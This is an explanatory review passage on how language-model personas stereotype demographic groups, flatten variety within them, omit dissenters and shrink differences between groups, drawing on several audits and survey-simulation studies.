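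In the forum setting, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The top five in the interviews were the same, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, with health first, followed by philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. Scores fell as the researchers narrowed "health" in five steps to questions such as what had helped someone's mental health in a very dark period, probably because a vague topic gives the model little to write about except the identity.

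The scores for "woman" and "Asian person" were low, which surprised the researchers, but a low score does not mean that a persona is free of stereotypes. When given no topic, one simulated woman reviewed her new vacuum cleaner and was delighted that it made cleaning easier. The measure detects when identity displaces the topic, so it can miss a stereotype that appears alongside the topic. It also compares GPT-4 only with itself, and nobody checked how often real non-binary people mention their gender when they discuss guitars.

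### An audit against real self-descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas with the people they were meant to represent. They recruited 141 Americans through Prolific and asked each six open questions about themselves, their aspirations, defining traits, average day, core values and skills. After removing answers they suspected were copied or written by a chatbot, they had 756 self-descriptions from 126 people. Of these people, 28 were Black, 26 Asian, 23 White, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native and 21 Hispanic, and six were multiracial or belonged to another group.

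In May 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same six questions as each of these people. They varied the detail in the prompt over four levels:

- race
- race and age
- race, age and gender
- a full profile, which added occupation, nationality and relationship status

With 126 people, three models and four levels, this made 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

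The researchers then used the log-odds method to find each group's distinctive words, with White personas as the reference for the other groups. They did the same for the answers people wrote. The table gives a selection of the top words.

| Group | Distinctive words in the models' answers | Distinctive words in people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black, atlanta, community, resilience, jazz | skills, home, analytical, career, tech |
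| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | asian, parents, heritage, immigrant, kimchi | learning, goal, math, patient, anime |
| Hispanic | latino, abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design, freedom |
| White | white, midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, house, children |

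Most of the words on people's own lists concern work, learning, home or faith, though some relate to identity. One list includes "Native", and "math" and "anime" on the Asian list could easily pass for stereotypes. A separate count of the most characteristic words in each set of texts gave a similar result. Words such as "people", "work" and "life" ranked high for people of every race, while the models' lists for minority groups included "heritage" and "vibrant".

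The models' answers were also more cheerful than people's. On a scale from −1 to +1, a language model trained to judge sentiment scored the answers for Hispanic personas at 0.81 on average, and answers by Hispanic people at 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias, meaning praise that hides a stereotype. But the models' answers scored higher than people's for every racial group, including White people, so part of the gap probably comes from the upbeat tone that chatbots use for everyone, and only the amount by which the gap is larger for minority groups is evidence of bias.

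The researchers also adapted four measures of creativity to compare how people and models tell their stories. The table gives the average scores for the least and most detailed prompts.

| Measure | What a high score means | Race only | Full profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Consecutive sentences differ in meaning | 1.165 | 1.267 | 1.276 |
| Diversity | Answers differ from one another | 1.621 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
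| Novelty | Variety within a racial group differs from variety in the whole collection | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.105 |
| Complexity | Rarer words and a wider spread of word meanings | 1.720 | 1.717 | 0.656 |

With a full profile, the difference in surprisal from the human score is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The gap is widest for complexity. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of needlessly elaborate wording rather than richer stories, which fits the word lists.

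Some of the scores are higher than the published formulas allow. The complexity formula cannot give more than 1. Diversity is the average distance between answers, which cannot be much above 1 when there are hundreds of answers. An unreported change of scale might explain the excess, so the direction of these gaps is more trustworthy than their size. The researchers also report complexity scores by race, which stay below 1, and the models score about twice as high as people in every group.

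Diversity also differed by race. When the prompt specified only race, diversity scores were 1.684 for White personas, 1.388 for Black, 1.190 for Hispanic, 1.110 for Asian and 1.101 for American Indian ones, while the human scores ranged from 1.857 to 1.974. Some loss of variety is inevitable because the 26 Asian participants were different people, but a race-only prompt is the same for all of them. That cannot explain why the Asian personas varied so much less than the White ones, whose prompts also specified only race.

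The novelty scores add little to this. Across the five groups, the models' novelty scores rise exactly as their diversity scores fall, because novelty is high when a group's members sound more alike than the collection as a whole.

### What happens when the profile is full

Racial and cultural terms remain distinctive even when a model can also write about a persona's age, job and marital status. A preprint of the audit, also titled *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), lists the distinctive words at each level of detail. With full profiles, White personas stood out for "husband", "bakery", "clients" and "advisor", along with "white". Hispanic personas still stood out for "hispanic", "roots", "abuela" and "vibrant", and Black personas for "black", "community", "hustle" and "resilience". The Asian list changed somewhat, adding "physicians" and "students" alongside "asian" and "korean".

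Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that race remains the dominant theme of the models' stories, however much else the prompt contains. Their word lists don't quite establish this, because they rank words by how well they separate one race from another, and jobs vary so much within each race that few job titles could rank high. A Hispanic accountant's persona might discuss accounting in five sentences and mention her grandmother in one, and "abuela" would still make the list. The lists do show that the models kept adding ethnic markers when they had other material to use.

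Novelty is a rough measure of how much the extra detail helped. It fell by about a third, from 0.453 to 0.314, but was still three times the human score.

### Whether the prompt invites talk about identity

One objection to comparing these personas with real self-descriptions is that the prompt tells the model it is a Hispanic woman, so it writes about being one. Nobody asked the human participants to discuss their ethnicity, so it is unsurprising that they wrote about work and family.

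The wording of the audit's prompt strengthens the objection. According to the preprint of *A Tale of Two Identities*, the prompt's instructions ended with "Your post must reflect your persona strongly". When race is the only attribute in the prompt, a model can hardly follow this instruction without emphasizing race. The human participants had also just selected their race on a form, and the introduction said that the study was about how people express their identities, but no one told them to emphasize race.

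The tasks also differed in length. The researchers asked the models for a paragraph of at least five or six sentences, but asked people for at least 500 words per question. A longer answer has more room for ordinary details. The audit's direct comparisons of words, sentiment, diversity and complexity between people and models control for neither difference.

Other comparisons do control for the prompt. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues gave models the same instruction that Kambhatla and colleagues had given crowdworkers, and the models' answers contained more words from lists of known stereotypes than the crowdworkers' did. Naming an identity in the prompt therefore cannot fully explain the difference. However, the comparison covers only two races and two early models, and the models used only a few of the listed words, all flattering, such as "tall". The models may describe bodies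 more often than people do, which could account for part of the difference.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) also gave people and a model similar tasks. Ten experts in human-computer interaction, none with much experience of writing personas, each wrote a fictional persona. Survey participants judged ten AI-generated personas to be more stereotypical and more positive than the experts' ten. The result is suggestive at best because each group had only ten personas, and it concerns personas in general more than minority ones.

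Personas prompted with the same instruction still differ in ways that the instruction alone cannot explain. The prompts for White personas also named a race and told the models to reflect it strongly, but when given full profiles, the models wrote about bakeries and clients instead. In *CoMPosT*, the prompts for "man" and "non-binary person" had the same form, but the model brought gender into guitar lessons only for the non-binary persona.

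They could still reflect a real difference, since Black Americans may bring up race more often than White Americans do. The audit provides some evidence against this, because words for race were nearly absent from the words that distinguished the human participants' answers. But an instruction to reflect a persona strongly might exaggerate a small real difference. A direct test would be to remove that instruction from the prompt, or to give people the same instruction. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* also examined how much the format of a prompt matters.

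The objection explains why a model might emphasize identity, but it does not make the answers accurate. A hospital that simulates Hispanic patients wants to know how real patients would describe their day. If they would talk about their shifts and their children, a persona that talks about its roots is misleading, whether the training or the prompt is at fault. The cause does affect the remedy, because a prompt is much easier to change than a model.

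### Stereotypes that nobody asked for

Another kind of test largely avoids the problem by measuring traits that the prompt does not specify. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as gender or religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Other models then extracted up to 18 further attributes that the writing model had chosen. If a prompt specifies a non-binary character, the story can be expected to mention gender, but the model chooses the character's job.

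The researchers kept an association between a group and a trait if it was statistically significant and the trait was at least twice as common in that group as among all characters. For example, if 10% of all characters worked in the arts, at least 20% of non-binary characters had to work in the arts. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

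All 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, placed non-binary characters disproportionately in arts and creative work, an association the raters judged harmful. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and larger or more capable models did not produce fewer. Claude Opus wrote stereotypes into its stories even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

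Le Jeune and colleagues did not collect stories by human writers, so their results do not show whether the models stereotype more than people would. The stories are also about fictional characters, so the results do not show how the models would describe themselves if asked to speak as a non-binary or Jewish person. But they make it unlikely that stereotyped portrayals ended with the models of 2023. Tests in English alone may also miss many of these portrayals, because about half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages.

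## Lost variety and missing dissent within groups

When Wang and colleagues asked their four models what it is like to be a non-binary person in America, the answers often described the same hardship of other people ignoring their pronouns. Non-binary participants wrote about pronouns too, but their answers were more varied. One explained, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. Any one of the models' answers could pass for a real person's, so readers can see the missing variety only by comparing many simulated answers with many real ones.

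### A hundred answers from each group

Wang and colleagues used the same sets of 100 answers as in their comparison of members and outsiders. They measured the variety within each set in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers contain
- the average distance between the embeddings of two answers
- the total variance of the embeddings, meaning how widely they scatter around their average
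- the number of options on the five-point scale that occur at least once in the 100 answers

Wang and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than human ones for nearly every combination of model, group and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave especially uniform answers, typically using only three of the five options.

An option counts if the model chooses it at least once in 100 answers. If a model chose an option 3% of the time, the chance of that option not appearing in 100 answers would be less than 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a missing option is probably one the model hardly ever chooses. The count can make a model look more varied than it is, because 98 identical answers plus one answer for each of two other options would count as three options.

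The four measures are not independent. If all embeddings have length 1, as they do in many versions of Sentence-BERT, the average cosine distance and the total variance are the same number. Style also affects the measures of wording and meaning. People vary in spelling, length and formality, while a chatbot writes in much the same style each time, so part of the gap probably doesn't reflect opinions. Only the count of options concerns the position an answer takes, and it compares participants' ratings of themselves with GPT-3.5's ratings of the models' answers. A participant who feels strongly may choose an extreme option for a text that an outside reader would call moderate.

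Any participants who secretly used a chatbot would have made the human answers more alike, narrowing the gap in variety between humans and models. The gap still appeared on almost every measure, so the general finding is hard to dismiss, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Whether minorities lose more variety

Models flattened White men as well as blind people. Wang and colleagues argue that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. That could be true even if models don't make minorities more uniform than majorities.

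Psychologists have studied a similar bias in people, who tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later research tied this bias to status, finding that members of dominant groups saw outsiders as more alike, but members of subordinate groups sometimes saw members of their own group as more alike than members of the dominant one.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for this pattern in ChatGPT. They had the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in thirteen formats, including biographies, self-introductions and horror stories. They generated 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in total. For each prompt, they calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of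 every two texts, a total of 124,750 pairs.

The two most similar stories about African American men both opened with "In a world divided by prejudice". In each, the hero overcame stereotypes through compassion and got others to embrace unity.

On average, two texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other than two texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Two texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than two about men. If the similarities followed a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A random pair about women would be more alike than a random pair about men 51% of the time.

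All of these differences are statistically significant, but that means little with 13 million pairs, especially since each text belongs to 499 of them. The main results also held when Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other ways of computing embeddings, which matters more. The gender gap was less stable within racial groups. Among White and Asian Americans, texts about women were more alike than texts about men with some embeddings and less alike with others.

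The racial difference in how alike the texts were arose partly because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority. But texts about minorities were also more alike among texts about hardship alone, and among texts about other topics. Lee and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that models see fewer examples of some groups in training or learn to associate them with a few stereotyped traits.

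The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show how much variety any group lost. It also used short texts about invented characters rather than opinions. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included human answers and comes closer to simulating respondents. Its race-only prompts also produced less variety for minority personas than for White ones.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from Lee's own follow-up work, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). In this work, GPT-4 completed prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression. Researchers can compare such short answers without embeddings, by calculating the probability that two randomly chosen completions differ. Across five studies, the differences between groups changed greatly from one situation to the next, and small, arbitrary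 changes to the prompt could alter them. The paper suggests that earlier results may partly reflect bias in the programs that compute embeddings. Such a program might, for instance, give the word "Asian" more weight than "White", and so rate two texts as similar because both contain "Asian".

The follow-up doesn't refute the earlier study, because one-word completions are too short to show much of the plot repetition that made ChatGPT's stories alike. But the 2026 audit also measured diversity as a distance between texts, and may have the same weakness. The evidence that models flatten groups in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they flatten minorities more than other groups.

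### What the training loss rewards

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on how models learn. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and a loss function called cross-entropy scores each prediction. They argue that this loss rewards the more likely output and so discourages a wide range of answers. They expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models on online text with similar losses.

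For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after some passage, 70% of texts continue with "support" and 30% with "oppose". If the model gives "support" a probability of q, its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "support" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
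| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

If 70% of the text says "support" and the model gives that answer probability q, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7. A model that gives "support" a probability of 99% has a higher average loss than one that gives it 50%, because its loss is 4.6 each time the text says "oppose". Erasing dissent therefore increases the loss, so the loss alone cannot explain near-unanimous answers.

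Pretraining could still produce flat personas in two ways. First, the passages that use a group's label can be a poor sample of what its members think. If most passages with the word "non-binary" mention pronouns being ignored, a model that matches the text perfectly will give repetitive answers.

The second is that mistakes about small groups barely raise the model's average loss. Predicting 0.99 instead of 0.70 in the example raises the loss by 0.78. If passages about the group make up one in 10,000, that adds only about 0.00008 to the average loss over all the text. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its loss very little by learning how opinions vary within such a group, though the loss doesn't push it towards unanimity either.

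### How post-training narrows the answers

Developers train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot, and this post-training often has a different goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best strategy for the chatbot changes the odds between two answers as follows:

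odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δr/β)

Here Δr is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out answering "support" 70% of the time and "oppose" 30%, so the odds of "support" are 2.33 to 1. If "support" earns 1 point more and β is 0.25, the odds rise to about 127 to 1, and the model answers "support" more than 99% of the time. If "oppose" earns the extra point instead, "support" falls to about 4%. Either answer can nearly disappear, even the one more common among the group's members.

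RLHF thus rewards near-unanimity whenever raters consistently prefer one kind of answer, even if they only mean to encourage politeness or caution. This would explain why Santurkar and colleagues got near-unanimous answers from text-davinci-003.

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests the effect of this training directly by comparing versions of the same model with and without it. The study used ten open models. Some had gone through RLHF or a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback. The others had either only been pretrained or had also learned to follow instructions from examples.

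In one task, people chose which of 88 colors they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, so the researchers could distinguish inconsistency in one person's answers from differences between people. This distinction matters for any simulated survey because if 100 simulated people each pick at random between the same two answers, the results look varied even though they all hold the same view. The second task asked which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The questions covered animals, which most people think about in similar ways, and American politicians, about whom people's views vary more.

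No model matched the human variety in the color task. Only a few did in the second task, and none of those had been trained on preference feedback. In the color task, models with that training were about as varied as their counterparts without it, or less so, except for Google's Gemma models when the researchers varied the randomness of the answers. Murthy and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces the diversity of a model's concepts. It cannot be the only cause, because most models without it also fell short of human variety. The tasks did not involve giving opinions or simulating minority groups.

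Political statements show a similar pattern. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, had seven models write 50 statements for each of many personas and measured the average distance between a persona's statements. Six of the seven were built from the same pretrained Llama 2 models, one small and one large.

| Post-training | Diversity, 7 billion parameters | Diversity, 70 billion parameters |
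|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers (TÜLU 2) | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| Direct preference optimization (TÜLU 2+DPO) | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 0.353 | 0.415 |

Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It produced 17% less diversity than imitation in the small model and 11% less in the large one. The Llama-2-Chat models scored even lower, but their developers used different training data, so the method may not account for the whole difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest diversity score, 0.186. Liu and colleagues did not test any model that had only been pretrained.

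Wang and colleagues found that Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also gave less varied answers than people, which shows that removing moralizing answers from the training data is not enough to prevent flattening. But this model had still learned to answer questions from example conversations. Such training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, on much narrower text. If the examples all have a similar tone and structure, a model that matches them closely will give similar answers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether flattening begins in pretraining or afterwards, and the prediction that it will persist as long as models are trained with this loss is weaker than it sounds.

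### Sampling settings and sparse prompts

The software that picks each token can also remove dissent. A setting called temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, a split of 70% and 30% becomes 84% and 16%, and at T = 0.2 it becomes 99% and 1%. At T = 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Anyone who simulates a group at a low temperature will lose most of its dissenters, even if the model's original probabilities match how common they are.

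However, Wang's and Liu's teams both used a temperature of 1, so this setting doesn't explain their results. At higher temperatures, GPT-4's sentences stopped making sense before its responses became as varied as people's.

Vague prompts are another possible cause of uniform answers, but only if the model fills in the missing details with the same typical person each time. A label such as "a Black woman" leaves out her job, her faith, her politics and most other things that make one Black woman's answer different from another's. A model that had learned how Black women's opinions vary would respond to that label with the full range of those opinions, so its answers should vary more when the prompt gives fewer details.

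Longer descriptions would solve the problem if missing detail were its main cause. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, political ideology, hobbies and appearance. They sampled the combinations to include unusual people. The models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as these personas, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 real respondents.

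To measure how evenly a population uses the five answer options, the researchers calculated E = 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers that each option receives. E is 5 if all the options are equally common and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. The human average was 3.69. Seven of the eight models scored lower, between 1.36 and 3.58, and the lowest, a Llama model trained for role play, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 4.49, but its answer patterns were mostly unlike those of any real respondent. Only 6% of the real respondents had a simulated person whose answers were close to theirs. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not help much, and the models still fell far short of human variety.

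Each profile specified whether a personality trait was low, neutral or high. In every model that followed these levels closely, the high and low personas were more than 6 standard deviations apart, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. The simulated population splits into clumps whose members answer almost alike. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models keep the attributes that are most prominent in stereotypes and discard the rest.

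These were personality questions, and the randomly combined personas did not match the people in the comparison group. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when the researchers gave it profiles of the real respondents, whose own answers were spread evenly. Most of the models were small and open, so larger commercial models may do better.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) report in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that as persona descriptions grew more complex, the personas moved closer together in the models' internal representations and behaved less differently in simulation tasks. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues instead found a small gain in diversity with full profiles. The two results may be compatible, because a simulated baker and a simulated accountant will use different words even if they think the same way. Detail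 did not restore the variety found among people in either study.

### Members who disagree with their group

Models can easily leave out dissenters because simulating one means giving a person a view that doesn't fit their label. Such people are common. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

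Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt states the unexpected view. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to its group makes its stated opinion less likely, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. The opinion only has to be significantly less common in that group than in the opposite one, so some of these personas may not hold a minority view within their own group.

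The experiment used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, and women and men. For each pair, the researchers took 20 Pew survey opinions on which the two groups differed most. They assigned each opinion to a persona from each group, so that it was congruous for one and incongruous for the other, and to a persona with no group label. The incongruous personas therefore did not have harder opinions to argue for than the congruous ones.

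The models wrote 105,000 statements. GPT-4 judged whether each supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,200. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

| Groups | No label | Congruous label | Incongruous label |
|---|---|---|---|
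| Liberals and conservatives | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Black and White people | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Women and men | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three pairs, models scored 9.7 percentage points lower on incongruous personas than on congruous ones. For politics, nearly one in four statements argued for the opposite of the view the prompt assigned. The smallest TÜLU model, which was trained only by imitation, did worst, with its score falling from 90.0% to 63.8%. A model that ignored the assigned opinion would score about 50%.

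The first column shows that the models could argue for these opinions well enough when the persona had no label. Adding a label that fits the opinion made almost no difference, while adding one that doesn't fit lowered the score by 6 to 16 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralize from what most members of a group believe, even when the prompt contradicts it.

A model's multiple-choice answers to the survey questions did not predict which opinions it could more easily be steered to argue for. Models were easier to steer towards the option they had favored in those answers only 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A researcher therefore cannot use these answers to predict which dissenters a model will misrepresent.

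GPT-3.5-Turbo almost always followed the assigned opinion on race and gender, with incongruous scores of 98.1% and 98.6%, but its score fell to 83.5% on politics. It also produced the least varied statements of the models. When simulating dissenting women, it wrote arguments for the assigned position, but in much the same words each time. Preference training may explain both results, since it makes models better at following instructions and narrows what they write.

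Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models follow instructions better, so they may well be able to portray a liberal who favors military spending if the prompt describes one. But people who simulate a minority group usually do so because they don't know who its dissenters are or what they think. If the prompt contains only a group label, the model has to come up with the disagreement itself, which is harder than the task the older models failed.

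Tests from 2025 suggest that models still represent disagreement within groups badly. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup and sometimes left out minority views altogether. The paper argues that a model with a persona prompt produces what people expect a member of the group to say. "Das Man" is Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "one" in phrases such as "one says".

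*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) examined the arguments that models generate for people with different demographic profiles. For half of the survey questions tested, the arguments supported the statement in the question whatever profile the prompt contained. The researchers then gave the models conflicting arguments, some linked to the person's sex and others to their education, but the models failed to weigh them and arrive at the person's answer.

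The paper argues that RLHF ties models to widely accepted moral values, which makes people who reject those values hard to simulate. The missing dissent fits this explanation, but a general tendency to say yes could produce the same result. Survey researchers also see this tendency in people, and they check for it by asking the question in reverse as well.

### How a correct average can hide missing dissenters

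On a single yes-or-no question, a correct average guarantees the right number of dissenters. If 70% of a group says yes and the simulation also gives 70%, then 30% must have said no in both. On a scale with more than two options, the guarantee disappears. In this invented example, 100 members of a group rate a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

| | Real members | Simulated members |
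|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose (1) | 20 | 0 |
| Oppose (2) | 10 | 0 |
| Neither (3) | 10 | 60 |
| Support (4) | 30 | 40 |
| Strongly support (5) | 30 | 0 |
| Average rating | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| E (evenness of options used) | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The simulation gets the average exactly right, but it leaves out all 30 opponents and everyone who feels strongly in favor. A researcher who compared only the averages would find no error.

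In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on different personas and rate how warmly each felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but they varied less than real people's ratings did. The relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings were also often wrong.

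Even on a yes-or-no question, a simulation can match a group's overall split while assigning the dissent to the wrong people. Suppose a minority group consists of 50 younger and 50 older people, and 15 in each half oppose a policy. A simulation might have all 50 younger people support it and 30 of the 50 older people oppose it. The total is still 70 to 30, but the simulation leaves out disagreement among the young and adds a false conflict between generations. Averaging over several questions can also hide missing dissent. If 70% of a group supports one policy and 30% supports another, a simulation that gives 100% and 0% has the same average support of 50%, with no dissent on either question.

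*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, points out that early validation studies mostly focused on whether a model reproduced the overall distribution of opinion, which can conceal a lack of diversity within subgroups. It adds that the field has no standard benchmark for variety within groups.

Checking for missing dissenters also takes far more human data than checking an average for the whole population. If a poll includes 20 members of a minority group and 6 of them disagree with the rest, the true share of dissenters in the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. A simulation that removed half of the dissenters, leaving 15%, would still be consistent with that poll.

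## Differences between groups shrunk, exaggerated or reversed

In *Necessary for What?*, the most detailed recent test, most of the simulated differences between groups were far too small, and some were reversed. Differences between groups of Pew's digital twins were often too large, as one might expect when simulations leave out dissenters, since that tends to push the averages of opposing groups apart.

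Wang, Shan and Ku tested this with two surveys of Americans. They took 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, and 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which covered national identity, immigration and trust in institutions. They had eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer each question as each respondent would. The prompt contained eight of the person's answers to other questions and, in some versions, a profile of 15 facts such as age, race, income and religion. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each answer option and averaged these probabilities over each group.

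In the study, a difference between groups counted as real if it was at least 5 points and statistically significant. The Pew data contained 1,281 such differences and the ISSP data 1,268. A model reproduced one if its simulated groups passed the same test in the same direction. The size didn't have to match, so a model that shrank a 20-point difference to 6 points could still get credit.

### Giving a respondent someone else's profile

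With only the eight earlier answers, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the differences in the Pew data. Adding the respondent's own profile raised this to 41.8%. The profile might help the model predict this particular person's views, but the model could also improve by giving every respondent labeled "Catholic" the answer it associates with Catholics, regardless of that person's earlier answers.

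This is label-following, or answering from the group label in the prompt more than from the other information about the individual. Wang, Shan and Ku tested for it by shuffling the profiles:

1. They kept each respondent's eight earlier answers in the prompt.
2. They replaced the respondent's profile with that of another respondent chosen at random.
3. The model predicted the answer to a new question.
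4. They grouped the predictions by the profile shown in the prompt and calculated the differences between groups.
5. They regrouped the same predictions by the respondents' real records and calculated the differences again.

After the labels are shuffled, a respondent's real group can affect the prediction only through the eight earlier answers. If the model relies on those answers, its predictions should still differ between real groups in step 5. If it relies on the label, the differences should appear in step 4 and mostly disappear in step 5.

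The median results for the Pew data were:

| Profile in the prompt | How the researchers grouped the predictions | Real differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | Real record | 22.6% |
| Respondent's own | Real record | 41.8% |
| Another respondent's | Real record | 12% |
| Another respondent's | Profile shown | 36% |
| None | Randomly assigned profile | 1% |

The shuffled predictions thus reproduced three times as many differences when grouped by label as when grouped by the real record of the person who gave the answers. The last row is a check that the grouping procedure doesn't create differences by itself. In the ISSP data, the figures for shuffled profiles were 25% by label and 12% by real record.

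For example, respondents with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the shuffled predictions, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped respondents by the income shown to the model, but 2 points when they grouped them by real income.

A good predictor should also pay some attention to the label, and a prompt that combines one person's answers with another's profile is unnatural. So the researchers ran the same test on a simple logistic regression fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question. It also followed the label, but when predictions were grouped by respondents' real records, it reproduced 27% of the Pew differences, compared with 12% for the median language model. In the ISSP data the gap was much smaller (15% against 12%).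 Language models are therefore not unique in following the label, but in the Pew data they relied less on the individual's answers than the regression did.

Other results fit this account. When the researchers gave seven of the language models only the respondent's profile, without the eight earlier answers, the models reproduced 40% of the Pew differences, almost as many as with the answers included. When the researchers removed religion and four other facts from the profile, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%.

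Companies often validate simulated respondents by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass much of that check using group labels alone, but it then represents worst the people whose views don't match their label, who are the dissenters some researchers want to hear from.

### How much the differences shrink

Even with the right profile, the language models shrank differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size. The median ratio of simulated to real differences was 0.21 in both surveys, so a 20-point difference would become about 4 points. For the statistical model, the ratio was 0.74 in the Pew data and 0.55 in the ISSP. Across both surveys, the language models missed 55% of the real differences, compared with 19% for the statistical model.

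White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven language models missed most of this difference, putting the two groups within 5 points of each other even though the prompt stated each respondent's race. The statistical model estimated a difference of 17 points.

The statistical model has an advantage because it learns from real answers to the question it is predicting. Nobody can fit such a model to a question that hasn't been asked yet, and simulation is most useful for those questions. The model's results still show that a respondent's profile and earlier answers contain enough information to recover most of the differences between groups.

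The median also hides wide variation between models:

| Model | Median ratio, Pew data | Differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.64 | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 60% |
| Statistical model | 0.74 | 82% |

The researchers ran two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, only on the Pew data. In all five model families that they tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more differences. Compression is therefore less severe in better models, but the best still missed about 40% of the differences. Gemma 4 31B has a median ratio closer to 1 than the statistical model does, yet it reproduced far fewer differences. A median near 1 can come from some differences being much too small and others much too large.

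### Circumstances and attitudes

Wang, Shan and Ku also divided the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about their attitudes, such as what the government should provide.

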